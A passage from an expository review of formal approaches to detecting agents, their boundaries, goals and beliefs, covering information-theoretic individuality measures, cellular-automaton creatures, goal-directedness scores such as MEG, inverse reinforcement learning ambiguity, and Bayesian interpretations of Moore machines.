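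Something can pass any of these tests without being an agent. If a boundary has distinct inputs and outputs, its recorded history determines how the outputs depend on past inputs, which is the object's policy. But the equations are symmetric between the object and its environment, so the same history also yields a "policy" for the environment. Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression. The current version of their method is not reliable for prediction, partly because its linear equations treat every nonlinear effect as noise.

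### Clustering the variables

A cruder search does without a model of the large-scale dynamics. It discards variables that hardly ever change and groups the rest into clusters whose members share a lot of information. It then tests whether each cluster has a blanket up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$I(\mu_{t+1};\eta_{t+1}\mid \mu_t,s_t,a_t)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In words, once the cluster's present internal, sensory and active variables are known, its next internal state and the next state of the outside should reveal almost nothing about each other. If the clusters fail, the procedure tries again with fewer and larger ones. When they pass, it classifies the variables of each cluster as inputs, outputs or internal variables, and everything else as environment.

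The procedure failed in three ways in trials on simulated worlds where a few simple controllers shared an environment. It soon merged controllers that interacted or used the same resource into a single agent. This follows from the design, because two agents that influence each other fail the test until the procedure puts them in one cluster. A looser tolerance would keep them apart but would also let more arbitrary clusters pass. The procedure also merged agents that behaved identically. For example, it would count a street full of lamps that switch on at dusk as one agent, since each lamp's state predicts all the others. Finally, it tended to put variables that rarely changed during the recording in the wrong class.

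Besides finding boundaries, the plan was to identify memory and goals. An internal variable would count as memory if adding its past values to the present values improved predictions of the cluster's next internal state. Goals would be inferred through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the recorded actions sensible. The code included neither step, so the trials only tested whether the procedure could find the controllers.

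### Things that predict their own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, look for persistence instead of separation. They propose that an individual is something that carries information from its past into its future. Let $S_n$ be the state of a candidate system at step $n$, and $E_n$ the state of everything else. They define

$$A^*=I(S_{n+1};S_n),\qquad A=I(S_{n+1};S_n\mid E_n),\qquad nC=I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n).$$

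"Organismal" individuality, $A^*$, measures how much the system's present helps predict its future. "Colonial" individuality, $A$, measures how much the system's present helps when the environment is already known. The remaining quantity, $nC$, is high when the environment largely determines what the system does next.

Suppose a switch flips whenever a signal arrives and otherwise stays as it is, and the signal arrives at random half the time. The switch's current position alone does not help predict its next one, so $A^*$ is zero. But the current position does determine the next one once we know whether the signal arrived, so $A$ is one bit. The current position carries information about the next only in combination with the environment, which Krakauer and colleagues think is often the case in microbes. A coin lying undisturbed on a table, equally likely to show heads or tails, scores one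 bit on both measures, the maximum for anything with two states.

Neither measure finds a boundary by itself. Krakauer and colleagues show that $A^*$ and $A$ never fall when the system takes in more variables, so without a penalty for size, the search would keep expanding the system towards the whole world.

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) score a group of species by how well its past population predicts its future population, then divide by the number of species to adjust for group size. They applied this measure to the Tangled Nature model, a simulated ecosystem in which each species' fitness depends on the populations of the others and mutant offspring belong to new species. At mutation rates up to 0.03, groups of five or six species scored highest. The best size fell to three at 0.04, and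 to a single species at 0.042 and 0.045. Above about 0.05 no population remained stable. Rajpal and colleagues describe the successful groups as having greater "information-theoretic agency" than single species, but a group could score well merely because its members keep one another's numbers steady. The best size may also depend on how they adjusted for group size.

*Community First Theory* applies similar measures to recordings of the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena*. Soon after division, when there were few cells, 97 per cent of them were strongly coupled to their siblings, and their own states added little to predictions of their futures. Later, in a community of eight, the states of 27 per cent of the cells effectively determined their futures. Each cell has a membrane and looks like an individual under a microscope throughout, so the measures evidently track something other than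 the boundary a biologist would draw.

### Gliders and other creatures

Cellular automata, such as the Game of Life, are good places to practise the search because their physics is completely known and nothing is hidden. The best-known pattern in the Game of Life is the glider, a group of five black cells that moves diagonally across the grid and, like a flame, has no fixed parts.

In 2014 Randall Beer classified all $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) possible perturbations of a glider by its surroundings according to how they changed its form, handedness and direction of travel, as described in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026). The set of perturbations that a system can survive is its "cognitive domain", a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Beer could list so many outcomes because he knew the rule and could apply it to any configuration,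 whereas a recording includes only the encounters that happened. He also started with the glider already identified.

Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, want a definition of an entity that works for gliders. Fixed variables will not do, so they use spatiotemporal patterns, which specify the values of any chosen cells at any chosen times. Almost all such patterns are junk, and a further criterion has to select the entities. One candidate, which Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, develops from earlier work with Takashi Ikegami and Polani, is complete local integration. A pattern $x_A$ qualifies if

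$$p(x_A)>\prod_{b\in\pi}p(x_b)$$

for every way $\pi$ of cutting it into parts $x_b$. However one cuts it, the whole is more probable than it would be if the parts were independent.

The criterion is easy to satisfy. In a world where no cell ever changes and each starts out black with probability 1/2, the pattern "this cell is black now and black at the next step" has probability 1/2. Its two parts also have probability 1/2 each, but the product of those probabilities is only 1/4, so the frozen cell counts as an entity.

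The frozen cell even acts, by Biehl and Polani's definition. In a world with fixed rules, nothing can do other than what the rules dictate, so they say that an entity acts if a different entity could have been in the same place, with exactly the same surroundings, and continued differently. The surroundings alone would then not be enough to predict what came next. The frozen cell acts by staying black, because it could have been white in the same surroundings and would then have stayed white. Biehl and Polani also require agents to be goal-directed, which would presumably exclude the frozen cell, but they have no formal definition of goal-directedness.

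Recent searches have focused on Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life in which cells take any value between 0 and 1. It contains many moving, self-repairing patterns that its users call creatures. According to *Flow-Lenia* (2025), Hamon and colleagues used an automated search to find resilient creatures with "features of sensorimotor agency". *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) extends this kind of search to whole ecosystems. These programs look for worlds where interesting creatures arise, which is a different task from finding an unknown agent in a given recording.

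An unchanging rule doesn't prevent these creatures from being agents if they respond differently in different circumstances, as some Lenia creatures do. *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter* (2025) contrasts living things, which act on their environment adaptively, with simple cellular automata, which typically act through a fixed rule that cannot adapt to new contexts. But bacteria are living things, and the laws of chemistry that govern them don't adapt to their circumstances either.

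Cool and colleagues took four Lenia creatures from a published catalogue and hid parts of the grid from them. A cell near a hidden region updates using only the visible part of its neighbourhood, scaled up to compensate for the hidden part. They started each creature in 360 directions in each of ten environments. Three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions, though nobody had designed them to, and the fourth usually died on contact. Cool and colleagues then placed a small hidden patch on each part of each creature's body. A creature made a large turn only when it became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The spots that produced large turns were next to spots where a patch killed the creature or left it unable to regain its form. The creatures turn because Lenia's dynamics restore a damaged creature's shape but not its heading.

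Cool and colleagues suggest that preserving its shape might be the creature's goal. They discuss Francis Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that it returns to the same set of states after disturbances. A ball in a bowl also does this. Heylighen excludes the ball by requiring the system to be far from thermodynamic equilibrium, but this also excludes Lenia, which has no explicit energy. Cool and colleagues would prefer a scale of goal-directedness that includes both the ball and the creature, and they leave open whether it can be built from the dynamics alone. The ball's place on the scale would mean little without a threshold for how much goal-directedness makes something an agent.

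### What a recording leaves out

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, proves that some facts about individuals are missing even from a perfect recording of a world. Suppose there are two worlds in which every cell holds two bits. In the first world, nothing ever changes. In the second, the first bit of each cell stays put and the second bit moves one cell to the right at every step. Suppose also that the first bits at two places, A and B, hold the same pattern, and that all the second bits are zero. Both worlds then produce the same motionless recording, because moving a row of zeros changes nothing. But if someone changes the second bits at A, the change eventually reaches B in the second world and not in the first. So no measure that uses only the recording can determine whether the two copies can affect each other.

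Recordings from many different starting states would expose the moving bits, so the result is less damaging where starting states vary widely in nature. It is a serious limit when there is only a single history, such as an economy's. Doubrovinski therefore defines individuals by how disturbances spread as well as by content. Most changes to a lineage's earlier state must carry forward into its later states, and two copies are distinct if changes to either do not affect the other.

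This definition works well on a rule that makes a cell black when an odd number of its four neighbours were black. Any pattern in a square of side $q$ splits into four separate individuals by step $q$, and exact copies of the original appear at every later step that is a power of two. A further test checks whether a region carries its own changes forward while shutting out changes from its immediate surroundings. But the rule treats every region the same way, so this test gives the same result for the pattern as for a blank square of the same size.

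An individual can be separate and persistent without pursuing anything. Suppose every recording of a bacterium shows it swimming left to a sugar cube. The recordings fit both a cell that seeks sugar and a cell that always swims left. Since the data are identical, every search described here would draw the same boundary and give the same score for either cell. Recordings with the sugar on the right would help, but one would still need a rule for deciding when "it seeks sugar" better explains what the cell did.

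## Behaviour that is best explained by a goal

We can choose between "it seeks sugar" and "it always swims left" by checking which explanation better predicts the cell's behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea, taken from Dennett's intentional stance, into a calculation. The method assumes that someone has already picked out the system and recorded its inputs and outputs, so it does not look for a boundary. It compares two ways of describing the record. A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* has a utility function and a model of the environment, and apart from occasional mistakes, it chooses the outputs that best serve the utility function.

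### Agents and devices

Nobody knows in advance which device or which agent the system might be, so Orseau and colleagues average over many of each. Let $M_d$ be the average probability that the devices give to the observed outputs, and $M_g$ the average probability that the agents give to them. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

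A falling stone counts as a device because Newton's laws explain the shape of its path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A program that plays Go well counts as an agent because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its millions of weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

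Suppose an animal in a maze makes ten left-or-right turns, all of them correct for reaching some food. A device model that treats every turn as a coin toss gives this record a probability of 1/1024. In an agent model, the animal might be heading for one of eight equally likely food sites and turn the correct way nine times in ten. This model gives the record a probability of at least $\tfrac18\times0.9^{10}$, or about 0.044, so the record favours the agent model by about 45 to 1. A single turn would not favour either model if four of the sites were to the left and four to the right, because both models would then predict a left turn with probability 1/2.

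A coin is a weak alternative to test the agent model against, though. Suppose all ten correct turns were to the left, and the device model consists of two equally likely rules, "always left" and "always right", each followed with probability 0.9 at every turn. The device model then gives the record a probability of about 0.17 and is favoured over the agent model by 4 to 1. A winding route to the food is much better evidence of a goal than a straight one, because few simple rules produce it.

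Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that they steered around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices could react only to the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which still allowed more than $10^{14}$ different rules. Their agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and an unknown error rate. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed behaviour under each explanation, so a lower number means a better fit.

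| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon by a poor route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The poor route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still favours an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. For the path that changes direction halfway, the result depends on whether the agent model allows a change of goal. When it didn't, the agent model scored 92.1 and the path favoured the device.

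The two clear results in favour of devices also depend on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one might say the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls", but the four goals included neither avoiding walls nor travelling in circles. One could instead include every computable rule and every computable goal, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. But in a general-purpose programming language, one can write an interpreter that turns any agent into a device and adds only a fixed length to its description. The agent explanation can then never beat the device explanation by more than that fixed amount, however long the record. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for long computations. This creates the opposite risk, that everything looks like an agent, because their scheme does not penalise agents for the computation used in planning. They propose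 to offset this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, for example by counting the length of the goal's description twice.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. The first is that very simple behaviour cannot be compressed. If a system makes one binary choice, no description in terms of goals will be shorter than the choice itself, even if the system made it for a reason. The second is that an object can suit a goal by accident, like a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Suppose the rock could have had any of a hundred sizes, and blocking the pipe is one of ten goals under consideration. The agent explanation then gives its actual size a probability of at least 1/10, while the device explanation gives it 1/100, so the rock looks like an agent. Kenton and colleagues would ask whether the rock would have been different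 if the pipe had been wider, which no record of the actual rock can show.

### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, on a continuous scale. In its main example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse can see the cheese and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

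To turn a goal into predictions, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a mouse could have, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d',s]}}.$$

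The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At $\beta=0$ it moves at random, at large positive values it nearly always makes the best choice, and at large negative values it nearly always makes the worst. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\log\pi_\beta(D\mid s)-\log\tfrac1n\right],$$

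where $D$ is the mouse's actual choice and $n$ is the number of options. It measures how much better the goal predicts the mouse than random guessing does. For this mouse the best fit is $\beta=\log 2$, which predicts the cheese exactly 80 per cent of the time. The average log-probability of its choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one binary choice. When there are several decisions, their contributions add up, so a long task can provide more evidence of a goal than a short one.

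If nobody knows the goal, one can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a corner while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. They first tested policies that acted at random some of the time. As the share of random actions rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the score for CliffWorld's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the highest score the search could find fell from 26.1 to 0.09. So even the least random policy looked about ten times more goal-directed towards some other goal than towards CliffWorld's own reward.

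In a second test the policies were always optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best goal the search found stayed between 32 and 35. The policies went to the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal containing only those squares explained them better than the reward they were optimal for. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search gives only a lower bound. With a single goal square it scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8, so it evidently missed a better goal.

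The score also depends on which variables one chooses to measure. Any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If one treats the size of the rock in the pipe as a decision, the rock gets the top score too. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment.

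In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise MEG using odd cases, such as a mouse looking for cheese where there is none, a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes. In each case, they argue, one cannot tell random behaviour from optimal behaviour. That is true, but MEG handles these cases sensibly. When every policy achieves the same utility, the goal predicts behaviour no better than random guessing, so the score is zero.

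Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat now or to secure the cheese for later. One can always add another condition to a goal, and many such conditions make no difference to anything the mouse has done so far. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the method models a single agent with no others in its environment. If two mice compete for the cheese and the first walks away from it, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The second mouse's best move then depends on the first mouse's reasoning, which may depend on the second's. Methods for such games exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

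### Ability and effort

A system may fail at a task because it is not trying or because it is not able, and a measure of success cannot separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system with what it could have achieved had it used its abilities fully:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full use of abilities}-\text{random performance}}.$$

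Suppose a model is asked to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm, and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If it builds 17 cm, it scores two-thirds, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choices. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its abilities allow.

Everitt and colleagues estimated abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. In their towers task, a model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had an error of about 10 per cent. They first asked the model for the height of a single block and recorded its mistakes. Then they simulated the towers that a builder making mistakes of that size would choose, and compared these with the towers the model built. Other tasks required models to split blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build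 towers despite random mishaps and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

In tests in the spring of 2025, most of the eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Most models could estimate a height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat.

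Everitt and colleagues describe this as unwillingness, but the model could also be unable to keep track of several subtasks, a skill that testing each subtask separately does not measure. The method also requires specifying a goal in advance. It measures how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so a low score may mean that the model is pursuing something else.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, Chiappetta and Mahari built a more recent test of intentionality from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. One part scores whether an AI system keeps a stable goal when its instructions are ambiguous, when someone tries to redirect it, and over many turns of conversation.

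### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, even if disturbed on the way. This definition avoids the question of who has the goal. His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program still arrives at the same answer. A closed building site with workers, materials and a blueprint is also an optimising system, because if someone removes a wall at night, the workers put it back. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

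A ball in a valley qualifies as well. Flint accepts this and grades systems by how many kinds of disturbance they can overcome. A barrier on the slope stops the ball, but a robot that is there to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. Like Heylighen's scale, Flint's has no threshold for agency.

The definition applies to the whole system, including both the optimiser and what it acts on. Sometimes these are easy to separate, as with a robot that moves a vase. But Flint argues that no part of a tree is the optimiser, even though the tree grows back after someone cuts it off at the base. He rules out its DNA because it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damage to a few copies hardly matters. The AI researcher Daniel Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, given that the person would earn nothing without it. Flint gives the same answer, comparing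 the question to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

This does not show where the agent's boundary is. As one clue, Flint suggests that a tiny change to a robot's memory can give the whole system a new target, while no tiny change will make the ball roll somewhere else. But Kenton and colleagues object that changing almost any part of a system changes its outcomes, so it is unclear how this clue would identify the part that makes decisions. On the building site, the easiest way to get a different house is to swap the blueprint, even though the blueprint is not the agent.

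### Many goals for one behaviour

Even when the boundary is known, behaviour does not determine a goal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, one of them is always the reward that is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy equally good. Early algorithms therefore looked for a reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This preference is sensible, but the researchers chose it rather than inferring it from the data.

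If the agent always acts optimally, an observer who can place it in enough different environments can in principle work out its goal, apart from an arbitrary choice of scale. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this no longer works if the agent may make mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which includes all of the person's biases and turns the reward into a policy, $p(R)=\pi$. Suppose somebody always chooses tea over coffee. At least three pairs fit:

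| Planner | Reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | tea 1, coffee 0 | tea |
| Takes the worst option | tea 0, coffee 1 | tea |
| Takes tea whatever the reward | 0 for both | tea |

More observations do not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and even then any reward function fits any policy if it is paired with a suitable planner. So whatever a machine does to serve the goals it infers people have, some reward function fits all the evidence and makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

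Most of their paper argues that preferring the simplest explanation, the natural remedy, fails too. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pair in the third row of the table needs only the policy and a few extra instructions ("do this, whatever the reward"), so it is close to the minimum. Reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible pair, as in the second row, adds only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

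Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is probably much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how people go wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would need many such details. This claim is a conjecture, and it could be wrong if the shortest description of human behaviour happens to specify a person's goals and biases. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, but still not simpler than its opposite.

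MEG has the same ambiguity. Multiplying a utility function by −1 leaves the score unchanged, because a negative $\beta$ compensates for it, so a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 both for wanting cheese and for wanting to avoid it. People would dismiss the second reading at once, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They think these assumptions do not come from observation. *Agents and Devices* makes one such assumption, that agents choose the best action most of the time.

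### Opening the box

Wentworth's reply, that one can look inside the system, helps with some of this. If the tea drinker is a computer program, it may look up a score for each drink and pick the highest, or it may just print "tea". The two programs behave identically, but only the first contains anything that could be a goal. If a program picks the drink with the lowest score, we can call the score a penalty, and the puzzle about perverse planners is then only about what to call the score. People are harder to interpret, because someone who resolves every night to give up coffee and orders one every morning presumably has both the resolution and the habit in their brain, and we couldn't tell even from a complete map of the brain which is the goal and which is the mistake.

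Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried both approaches on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They had it find its way to a goal square on grids that it could see in full. It did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but equally well when they rotated or mirrored a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it did this because it had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games, rather than because it wanted keys, as one might conclude from its behaviour alone.

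They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the reconstructed one, so many apparent failures could be sensible moves by a system with a mistaken map. Some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves. Overall, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were right on the reconstructed grid, compared with about 87 per cent on the real one. Arghal and colleagues attribute the lower figure to forcing a blurred map to give one position for the model and one for the goal.

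They also tested whether the model uses this information, by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a run with a different goal or a different position for the model. Its moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. An outsider may therefore be able to reconstruct a map that the model doesn't use to choose its moves. Because the whole grid was visible at every step, the experiment also could not show whether the map changes as a belief should when there is new evidence about something hidden.

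## Checking whether internal states behave like beliefs

A belief should change in the right way when new evidence arrives, so one can test whether an internal state is a belief by watching how it changes. Suppose a dial inside some device points to 50 per cent. Someone proposes that the dial is the device's belief about whether it will rain tomorrow, and that the device takes a fall in air pressure to be three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. If the device then detects a fall in pressure, the dial should move to 75 per cent. If it moves to 60, the proposal is wrong, even if the dial tends to be higher before rain. The test requires knowing how the internal state responds to every possible input, which a record of behaviour does not provide.

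### Moore machines and interpretation maps

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) made the test precise in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They describe a system by its internal states, its possible inputs and an update rule $\mu(m'\mid s,m)$, which gives the probability of moving from state $m$ to state $m'$ on input $s$. If each state also has a fixed output $\omega(m)$, the system is a *Moore machine*. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, a push locks it again, and its output is whether the arm will turn. Biehl and Virgo (2022) note in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* that Moore machines can represent the digital computers that control most artificial agents.

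To interpret a machine, an observer adds two things that are not parts of it. One is an *interpretation map* $\psi$, which assigns to each state $m$ a probability distribution $\psi(h\mid m)$ over some hidden feature $h$ of the outside world. This distribution is the belief. The other is a model $\phi(s\mid h)$ of how likely each input is for each value of $h$. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input $s$ can take the machine from $m$ to $m'$,

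$$\psi(h\mid m')=\frac{\phi(s\mid h)\,\psi(h\mid m)}{\sum_{g}\phi(s\mid g)\,\psi(g\mid m)}.$$

The right-hand side is Bayes' rule. The new state's belief must be exactly what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the old belief after seeing $s$. If the hidden feature can change between inputs, the model must also describe how it changes, and the new belief is about its new value. Engineers call this Bayesian filtering.

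### Two readings of a coin counter

One of the examples that Virgo and colleagues give is a machine that counts heads and tails. Its state is a pair of numbers $(j,k)$, which we can start at $(1,1)$. Heads adds one to $j$ and tails adds one to $k$. Let $h$ be the coin's chance of landing heads, and assign to each state the belief

$$\psi(h\mid j,k)\;\propto\;h^{\,j-1}(1-h)^{\,k-1},$$

which statisticians call a Beta distribution. At $(1,1)$ it is flat, so every bias is equally likely. When the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief by $h$, the probability of heads, and the result is $h^{\,j}(1-h)^{\,k-1}$. This is the Beta distribution for the state $(j+1,k)$, which is where the machine goes. Tails works the same way with $1-h$. The reading is therefore consistent in every state, although the machine does nothing but add one to a counter.

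The same machine can be consistently interpreted in another way. Suppose the coin's probability of landing heads is either 3/4 or 1/4, and the two are equally likely at first. Each head then triples the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail divides them by three. After $d$ more heads than tails, the probability that the coin favours heads is $3^d/(1+3^d)$. The machine stores both counts, so its state determines $d$ and therefore this belief, which also updates correctly.

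| Tosses so far | Chance of heads next, Beta reading | Probability of the heads-favouring coin, two-coin reading | Chance of heads next, two-coin reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 40 heads, 38 tails | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

After 78 tosses, we can describe the machine either as believing that the coin is close to fair or as being 90 per cent sure that it is heavily biased. Both descriptions fit its dynamics perfectly.

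But they do not fit every description. A simpler machine that stores only the difference $d$ can hold the two-coin belief but not the Beta belief, because it is in the same state after 3 heads and 1 tail as after 40 heads and 38 tails. The test can therefore refute a specific claim about what a machine believes.

### Consistent but wrong

The consistency condition doesn't depend on how the inputs are generated. If someone feeds the counter strictly alternating heads and tails, on the Beta reading it becomes more and more certain that the coin is fair, and it keeps giving roughly even odds on the next toss even though the alternation makes that toss predictable. On this reading, the counter assumes the tosses are independent and has no state that could represent the pattern.

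Virgo and colleagues deliberately allow for false beliefs. A system that reasons correctly in one environment may end up in another where the same inferences are false, even though its internal workings haven't changed. People have false beliefs, and any theory meant to find beliefs in a machine has to allow for them too. If we could credit Levine's lost drone only with true beliefs, we would have to conclude that it wanted to deliver pizza to the highway. Work on the free energy principle usually takes a system's model from its actual environment, which leaves less room for such errors.

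### Adding goals

The coin counter believes things, on either reading, but it doesn't act. Biehl and Virgo extend the test to goals with a standard type of problem, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is the setting Levine described, with a belief $b$ about a hidden state $h$, except that each action $a$ also earns a reward $r(h,a)$. An ideal solver takes the action

$$\pi^*(b)=\arg\max_a\Big[\sum_h b(h)\,r(h,a)+\gamma\sum_s P(s\mid b,a)\,V^*(b_{a,s})\Big].$$

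The first sum is the expected immediate reward. In the second, $b_{a,s}$ is the solver's revised belief after action $a$ and input $s$, $V^*$ is the maximum expected reward from that belief onwards, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A Moore machine solves the POMDP if its beliefs pass the consistency test and its output in every state is the best action for the belief assigned to that state:

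$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m)).$$

Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation of this kind. The reward exists only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives it. The machine's actions only have to be the best ones according to its own model, so a machine with a bad model can act terribly and still count as an agent.

Suppose the difference-storing machine outputs "heads" when $d$ is positive and "tails" otherwise. We can interpret it as holding the two-coin belief and wanting to guess the next toss correctly. At $d=2$, "heads" is the best output because it has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The machine doesn't need to plan, since its guesses don't affect the coin. If it gave the opposite outputs, we could interpret it as having the same beliefs but wanting to guess wrongly.

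Biehl and Virgo take their own example from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978, in which actions affect what happens next. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of the first of two hidden states. The machine takes one action when this number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. From 0.5, the number moves to 0.648 or 0.12, depending on the input, and Bayes' rule gives exactly the same probabilities.

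Every deterministic Moore machine satisfies this definition. We can assume that the world contains a hidden twin of the machine, which receives the same inputs and changes state in the same way. The reward is 1 for giving the output that belongs to the twin's current state and 0 for any other output. If we interpret the machine as certain that the twin's state is the same as its own, it updates this belief perfectly and always acts optimally. Under this interpretation, a turnstile believes there is a hidden turnstile that gets the same coins and pushes, and its goal is to turn exactly when the hidden one would.

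### Attributing goals to behaviour alone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore internal states. They imagine a theorist who cannot see inside a system but knows how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, including the probability of each response if it sometimes acts at random. The theorist attributes a *teleo-environment* to the system, an imagined world that receives the system's actions and returns inputs to it. At each step this world may also emit a success signal, which the system cannot see. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would be more likely than the system's to produce the signal at least once.

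This changes several of the earlier definitions. There is no interpretation map, because there are no internal states to map. A single success replaces total reward. Belief and goal are also combined, because the teleo-environment specifies both how the world works and what counts as success.

McGregor and colleagues condition the attributed belief on the agent's inputs and actions and also on its not having succeeded yet, even when it has. They call this value-laden filtering, and they use it because only one success matters. Suppose an agent's first move succeeds nine times in ten, but the agent never finds out whether it did. Action A would bring a second success if the first move succeeded, but only action B can bring a first success if it failed. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the agent is probably in the situation where A works. But it should choose B, because its choice makes a difference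 only if the first move failed. The theorist can recover ordinary Bayesian updating by choosing a slightly different imagined world, in which success never happens twice.

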